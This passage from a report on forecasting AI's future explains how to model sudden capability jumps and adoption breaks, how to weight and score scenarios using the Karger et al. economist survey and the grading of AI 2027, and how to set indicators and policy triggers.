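The average gain is 165 points, which none of these paths produces. Raising the yearly gain to 16.5 points would give the right average but remove the sudden change that the forecaster wanted to test. It is better to calculate the outcome for each path separately, with the jump in different years, because a jump in 2028 leaves much less time to respond than one in 2036.

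The yearly probability of a jump is mostly a judgement. If reasoning models count as the only jump in about four years of data, the simplest estimate is one every four years, but a standard 95 per cent interval for rare events runs from about a 1 per cent to a 75 per cent chance each year. The size of the jump also matters, since that one was worth about six months of progress, not two years.

A second fix is to let the growth rate switch during the scenario. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing power, because developers could then no longer expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power. The Epoch index showed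 no such slowdown by September 2026.

A model can represent sudden change by switching between two annual growth rates. Suppose the index gains 15 points in a fast year and 8 in a slow one. A fast year has a 20 per cent chance of being followed by a slow one, and a slow year has a 10 per cent chance of being followed by a fast one. Starting with a fast year, the expected gain over ten years is about 118 points, compared with 150 if every year is fast and 80 if every year is slow. A third growth rate, with a small chance of starting each year, could represent AI that speeds up its own development.

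Nobody would immediately notice a switch between slow and fast growth, because the two differ by only 3.5 points after six months, which is about the margin of error for leading models. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring to detect discontinuities, with several indicators updated much more often than once a year. That would help, provided the indicators don't all rely on the same few benchmarks.

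### Breaks in the adoption curve

An adoption curve can have breaks even if capability grows smoothly. To model a break, the forecaster chooses a date for the event that causes it and changes the speed of adoption, the ceiling or the number of users on that date. The table starts from the earlier middle scenario for American firms, which has a ceiling of 75 per cent. Adoption reaches 41 per cent by August 2028, when the event happens.

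| Event in August 2028 | August 2030 | August 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 73% |
| The speed doubles because office software includes AI at no extra charge | 68% | 75% |
| An accident stops new adoption for a year | 50% | 72% |
| A third of users give AI up, then growth resumes | 46% | 71% |
| A law lowers the ceiling to 50% | 46% | 50% |

Losing a third of users gives the same result in 2030 as lowering the ceiling, but by 2035 the two results are 21 points apart. An accident or a law therefore matters most to a long-range forecast if it permanently prevents some firms from using AI, while a temporary shock matters mainly for planning the next few years.

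An accident that slows adoption may also lead to a safety law, so some events should change several curves at once. Drawing these changes independently would produce many futures in which the public panics but no government acts, and others in which a government passes a strict law with nothing to prompt it.

### Rerunning the unprotected-use example

This version of the earlier example moves the midpoint of deployment from 2030 to 2027 and doubles the speed of deployment to 1.0, while the safety practice spreads as before.

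| Year | Deployment, sudden case | Safety practice | Unprotected use, original | Unprotected use, sudden case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 2027 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 2028 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 2029 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 2030 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 2032 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 2034 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 2036 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
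| 2040 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The peak rises from about 0.47 to 0.73 and comes nearly three years earlier. At the same error rate as before, the worst year has about 1,460 serious errors instead of 940. The total for 2026 to 2040 rises from the equivalent of 4.6 years of full deployment without safeguards to 6.8 years. By 2036 the two cases are almost the same, so a forecaster who compared only the final years would miss nearly all the extra harm.

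The earlier midpoint raises the peak more than the higher speed does. Moving the midpoint to 2027 alone raises the peak to 0.63, while doubling the speed alone raises it to 0.57.

The sudden case also assumes more deployment in 2026 than the original did. If deployment starts from the original 12 per cent, a speed of 1.0 puts its midpoint in 2028 and lowers the peak from 0.73 to 0.68. A one-year freeze on new deployment in 2028 would lower the peak of the sudden case by the same amount.

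To cancel the effect and bring the peak back to 0.47, the midpoint of the safety practice's adoption would have to come about four and a half years earlier, in the middle of 2029 instead of 2034. A law could raise coverage faster than that. If it covered half of all uses from the start of 2029, users complied in 90 per cent of those cases, and the other half followed the original safety curve, unprotected use in 2029 would be 0.40 instead of 0.72. The same law in 2031 would lower unprotected use by a similar amount, but only after the peak had passed.

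## Weighting, scoring and revising the scenarios

In the unprotected-use example, AI use without a safeguard peaks at 0.47 if deployment is gradual and at 0.73 if it is sudden. A regulator deciding how much to spend on safeguards would want to know how likely each case is, but people who build scenarios disagree about whether they should give probabilities.

### The dispute over probabilities

Government foresight teams usually decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios. The Government Office for Science gives none for its AI scenarios, and the IPCC's definition of a scenario excludes probabilities. One good reason is that the future partly depends on what the reader does. If a minister hears that developers have a 70 per cent chance of ignoring outside audits, the minister may pass a law that makes the figure wrong. Readers can also use a low probability as an excuse to ignore a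 scenario. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

The usual argument for assigning probabilities to scenarios is that readers will otherwise supply their own. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued this in Nature in 2001, after the IPCC had published 40 emissions scenarios without saying which were more likely. He preferred rough estimates from experts to guesses from people who knew less. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities from the natural sciences don't apply to social choices. But many researchers had already treated a single scenario from the 1992 set as their baseline, which supports Schneider's point about readers.

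A detailed storyline is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so forecasters can estimate how likely each of several scenarios is to turn out closest to the truth. These probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

Detail also distorts people's judgement of probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely, because it includes the first. Yet the typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave people a reason to expect the suspension,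 much as a good scenario explains how an accident leads to a new law. It is therefore safer to ask people for the probability of an outcome before they read the story behind it.

### A survey that asked for weights

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely three AI scenarios were and what would happen to the American economy in each. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

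| By the end of 2030 | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories can make rapid advances in solar cells | AI cuts years of research to months or days |
| Software | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI can outperform every freelance software engineer |
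| Physical work | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can | Robots can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The scenarios describe only what AI can do, and a task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people can today. Respondents estimated which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best overall match in 2030.

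The groups gave similar answers. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a probability of 12.6 per cent, and the public gave it 18.1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the combined probability of moderate or rapid progress as 61 per cent among economists and 62 per cent among AI experts. Individual economists differed much more. A quarter gave slow progress a probability of at least 60 per cent, and another quarter gave it less than 17 per cent.

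Each scenario combines thinking and physical work, which may not advance together. METR's 12-hour time horizon for February 2026 suggests that the software part of the slow scenario may already be close, although METR's tasks are tidier than paid work. Household robots are much further behind. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly expected faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

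The sample of experts is also small and possibly unrepresentative. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (about 3 per cent) finished the survey, and the researchers later excluded some who didn't meet their criteria. They had hoped to recruit 50 very well-known economists but got two. They reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but this can't correct for differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents.

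### What economists expect in each scenario

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. "Overall" means their forecast without assuming any scenario, and the two growth rates are five-year averages.

| | Latest figure in the survey | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
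| Growth in total factor productivity a year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | About 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

The last row is the most useful for an uptake scenario. Even if AI can outperform people at most tasks by 2030, economists expect people to use it in only about a quarter of their working hours that year. Slow and uneven adoption was also their most common reason for expecting modest growth. They mentioned electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity measurably.

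Their forecasts for rapid progress would still mean large changes. Growth of 3.5 per cent would approach the post-war boom's rate of about 4 per cent a year, and roughly ten million people would have left the workforce by 2050 because of AI. AI experts expected faster growth under rapid progress, with a median of 5.3 per cent in 2050. Every group's median was far below the 30 per cent that some researchers have discussed. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently.

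The surveyed economists' 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 1 to 7 per cent, which is too wide to give investors much guidance. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* (2026) nevertheless recommends the survey to them as "a more grounded roadmap".

### Combining the weights with the forecasts

To get one forecast from several scenarios, a planner multiplies each result by its probability and adds them up. For growth in 2030, the economists' medians were 2.0 per cent under slow progress, 2.6 under moderate and 3.3 under rapid:

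0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.47

This almost exactly matches the economists' overall forecast of 2.5 per cent. For 2050, suppose growth would be 2.0 per cent after slow progress and 2.8 per cent after moderate progress. With the economists' 3.5 per cent for rapid progress, the weighted average is 2.6 per cent, again close to their forecast of 2.5 per cent.

The figures needn't match exactly, because medians from a group don't combine like averages. Suppose three economists think slow and rapid progress are equally likely. Anna expects growth of 0 per cent with slow progress and 4 with rapid progress, so her overall forecast is 2. Ben expects 2 per cent in both cases, and Clara expects 3 and 6, which average 4.5. The group's medians are 2 for slow progress and 4 for rapid progress, which average 3, but its median overall forecast is 2.

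Some gaps in the survey are larger. For growth in labour productivity in 2030, the economists' median forecasts for the three scenarios were 2.0, 2.5 and 3.2 per cent, which give a probability-weighted average of 2.4. Their overall forecast was 2.0, the same as for slow progress. The use of medians may explain this gap, but some economists may also have given overall forecasts that didn't fully reflect their own probabilities. A planner should calculate both figures and investigate any large difference.

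The weights have little effect on the growth forecast. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 per cent, while keeping the ratio between the probabilities of slow and moderate progress the same, would increase the forecast for 2030 only from 2.5 to 2.8 per cent.

### What economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues also divided the variation in the forecasts into four parts. For growth in 2030, economists' answers gave these shares:

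| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from economists being unsure of their own answers. Disagreement between economists makes up only 16.4 per cent, and nearly all of it concerns the effects of AI rather than the pace of progress. By 2050 disagreement makes up a larger share, especially for the proportion of adults working or looking for work, where disagreement within scenarios accounts for 40 per cent of the variation.

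This contradicts Cunningham (2025), whom Karger and colleagues quote as arguing that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". Their method could have produced a result that supported him. In an invented example, two forecasters expect growth of 6 and 8 per cent under rapid progress and about 2 per cent otherwise, and differences between scenarios account for 89 per cent of the variation.

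One weakness of the calculation is that Karger and colleagues had to combine slow and moderate progress into one category, because they asked for ranges only for the overall forecast and for rapid progress. Two economists who disagree about whether slow or moderate progress is more likely therefore appear to disagree about AI's effects. But the economists' growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart, so by rough arithmetic this explains just one or two of the 16 points.

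The choice of respondents is a more serious problem. If the sample had included many people who expect growth of 20 or 30 per cent after rapid progress, the probability of rapid progress would have mattered far more. The finding applies to people who think even very capable AI will change the economy fairly slowly.

In February 2026, the median economist on a separate panel gave rapid AI progress a 20 per cent probability, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey, yet the panel's economic forecasts were very similar. The higher probability could reflect faster AI progress during the survey or simply a different group of people.

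### Choosing a policy without agreeing on weights

A planner who distrusts all these probabilities can look for a policy that works tolerably in every scenario. Suppose a government is deciding how to check AI systems. The table gives the total cost of each policy in billions of pounds, including any harm it fails to prevent. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
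|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 20 | 15 |
| Train inspectors now and require audits later if necessary | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Require full audits now | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Regret is how much more a policy costs than the best policy for the scenario that occurs. Training inspectors is never the cheapest policy, but its regret is never more than £3 billion. The regret from waiting could be £15 billion.

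People can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about the probabilities. With the economists' weights, training inspectors has the lowest average cost, at £3.3 billion. If the ratio between the probabilities of slow and moderate progress stays the same, training inspectors remains the cheapest option on average for any probability of rapid progress between about 11 and 49 per cent. The quarter of economists who put rapid progress below 7 per cent would still do better to wait, by their own estimates. The weights therefore matter when they are close to a threshold.

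Looking for a robust policy still requires some judgement about probabilities. Suppose the government adds a scenario in which anything short of full audits leads to a £500 billion disaster. Full audits then have the smallest maximum regret, even if the chance of that scenario is one in a million. Deciding which scenarios are likely enough to include is therefore a rough kind of weighting.

Sarma and colleagues recommend policies that are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. They consider strict near-term safety requirements a bet that powerful AI will arrive early. Such rules can discourage open-source development and favour large companies that can afford to comply. These harms are easy to overlook because they include products that were never built.

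### Scoring the forecasts

If progress turns out to be moderate, we will never learn whether the economists' growth forecast for rapid progress was any good.

The probabilities themselves are easier to score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If 2030 most resembles moderate progress, the economists score:

0.386² + (1 − 0.474)² + 0.14² = 0.45

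Lower scores are better, and equal weights would score 0.67. The economists' forecast would score 0.62 if progress were slow and 1.11 if it were rapid. Rapid progress would still be only weak evidence against the economists, because they gave it a 14 per cent chance, and events with that probability should happen about one time in seven. A useful test needs many predictions with earlier dates.

*AI 2027* contains enough predictions to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with the first year of events and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

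| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American developer's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The score on SWE-bench Verified was 72 per cent at the time of the prediction and rose by less than a fifth of the expected amount. Revenue grew slightly faster than expected.

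Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure depends on how they averaged the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Taken individually, the predictions have a mean pace of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to group them by subject first, which gives 58 to 66 per cent, because they didn't want computing power to dominate. Grouping by subject is sensible, but forecasters should choose their averaging method before they see the results.

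They then used the slower pace to revise their dates. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI fully automating coding and then far exceeding human ability during 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, which moves the start of this period to late 2027. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

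This correction assumes that the 2025 error will continue at the same rate, although the story predicts acceleration. The length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success was almost exactly on the original model's schedule. But that model expects it to reach three working weeks, or about 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's estimate was about 70 minutes in February 2026, so the length would have to double roughly every seven weeks for the rest of the year. METR's fastest estimate of the recent trend was a doubling every 89 days. The close match in 2025 therefore did little to test the predicted acceleration, which is the most important part of the story.

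The published graph also contained an error, and progress was only 66 per cent as fast as the graph showed. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both results, so readers can judge the original claim as well as the corrected model.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* rates most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions as on pace, but these are harder to grade than numerical ones. A reader commenting on a copy of the paper objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned", meaning that it does what its developers intend, until something goes wrong. Forecasters have the same problem with safety practices if they predict good behaviour instead of something they can count.

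### Short records and long records

Forecasters have made errors in both directions on AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

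By contrast, respondents to the AI Digest's survey, the subject of Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, they predicted a score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81 per cent. But they predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue. Scaling every AI forecast up or down by the same amount would therefore be a mistake.

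Hit rates can also mislead. The State of AI Report (2026) graded 69 of its own one-year predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48 per cent hit rate shows little about skill without a probability for each prediction, because the same rate would be far more impressive for bold predictions than for safe ones.

Older AI forecasts, like the Wanless Review with its accurate total and inaccurate parts, show why it helps to score components separately. Another comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's article quotes Scott Alexander's review of forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both came close on spending and the price of computing power, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year when the actual rate was 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms would improve nearly fourfold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

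There is very little evidence on the accuracy of forecasts that cover decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues examined estimates that experts made in 1988 and 1997 of the risks of countries acquiring nuclear weapons or changing their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also declined faster over longer periods.

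This gives some hope for long-range forecasts on subjects where expertise already improves short-range ones. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects, and AI capability changes quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

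### What to watch

Forecasters can learn before 2040 that a scenario is going wrong. Sarma and colleagues list indicators for reasoning, the automation of AI research, economic effects, investment in computing power, and abilities that threaten national security. Their list omits whether developers follow safety practices, so the table adds that. The figures come from the earlier examples and the economists' forecasts, and the thresholds lie roughly halfway between neighbouring paths.

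| What to watch | What the paths predict | When to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI completes software tasks of a working month with 80% success in independent tests | November 2027, June 2028 or December 2029 | Use the fastest path if this happens before March 2028, or the slowest if AI still fails these tests in March 2029 |
| Adoption: twelve-week average share of American firms using AI in August 2028 | 32%, 41% or 52% | Use the slow path below 36%, or the fast path above 46% |
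| Depth of use: share of American working hours in which people use generative AI in 2030 | 8%, 13% or 24% | Use the economists' slow scenario below 10%, or their rapid scenario above 19% |
| Safety practice: how many of five developers abandon the same commitment in one year | 10% or 30% of followers drop it each year | Reconsider the lower rate if two or more abandon it |

Missing data shouldn't count as a result. If nobody has built tests with tasks as long as a working month by March 2029, the forecaster has learned nothing about capability from that indicator.

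A forecaster can turn the safety row into a probability. If each of five developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning a commitment in a year, the chance that at least two do is about 8 per cent. At a rate of 30 per cent, it is about 47 per cent. A forecaster who started out considering the two rates equally likely should give the higher rate a probability of about 85 per cent after learning that two or more developers have abandoned the commitment. If one developer abandoned it because another did, the evidence is weaker, because the two decisions weren't independent.

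Forecasters can revise scenario weights in the same way. One of RAND's proposed triggers is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Suppose the chance of seeing this by the end of 2028 is 2 per cent if progress is slow, 30 per cent if it is moderate and 80 per cent if it is rapid. Starting from the economists' weights, the two possible results lead to these probabilities:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
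|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI completes such projects | 3% | 54% | 43% |
| AI doesn't complete them | 51% | 45% | 4% |

RAND's other trigger, AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, is harder to observe. Developers have the best information, but Sarma and colleagues think competition and the risk of regulation may make them reluctant to share it. Someone would also have to define "substantially" before people could agree on whether the trigger had been met.

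### What a trigger should do

Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessing a plan but caution against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed many thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully predict.

Officials can easily ignore a trigger that only starts a discussion. A reasonable compromise is for the government to commit in advance to reviewing the plan within a set time, such as 60 days, and publishing its decision with reasons. It can still decide that no change is necessary.

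Different policies also need different triggers. An AI system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before any firm adopts it, so capability tests should trigger security measures. Actual job losses can trigger support for displaced workers, though Sarma and colleagues point out that governments need years to set up retraining and benefit systems. If governments waited for unemployment to rise before starting that work, the first people to lose their jobs would go without help.

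### Keeping the scenario able to fail

Revising a scenario can make it more accurate, but it can also keep it from ever being proved wrong, and rescaling the dates is a particularly easy way to do this. If events move at 65 per cent of the predicted pace one year and 40 per cent the next, forecasters can keep postponing the ending. They need to set a limit in advance, such as abandoning the scenario if progress stays below half the predicted pace for two years. They should also check whether events happen in the predicted order, because rescaling the dates can't repair a scenario if the effects come before their supposed causes.

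When a scenario is revised, the original version should stay public and be scored separately. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released separate, dated updates to its forecasts in January and April 2026, so readers can compare them with its earlier forecasts. A new forecast shouldn't receive credit for events that happened before it was written.

Writing down what would change a verdict also helps, because otherwise a prediction could remain "too early to grade" indefinitely. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

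A prediction should also name the exact survey question or test that will be used to score it, because organisations change these. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, measured adoption rose from about 10 to 18 per cent, and a forecaster who had predicted 15 per cent could have claimed success. If the Bureau drops the named question, the forecaster should mark the prediction as unresolved unless a replacement had already been agreed.
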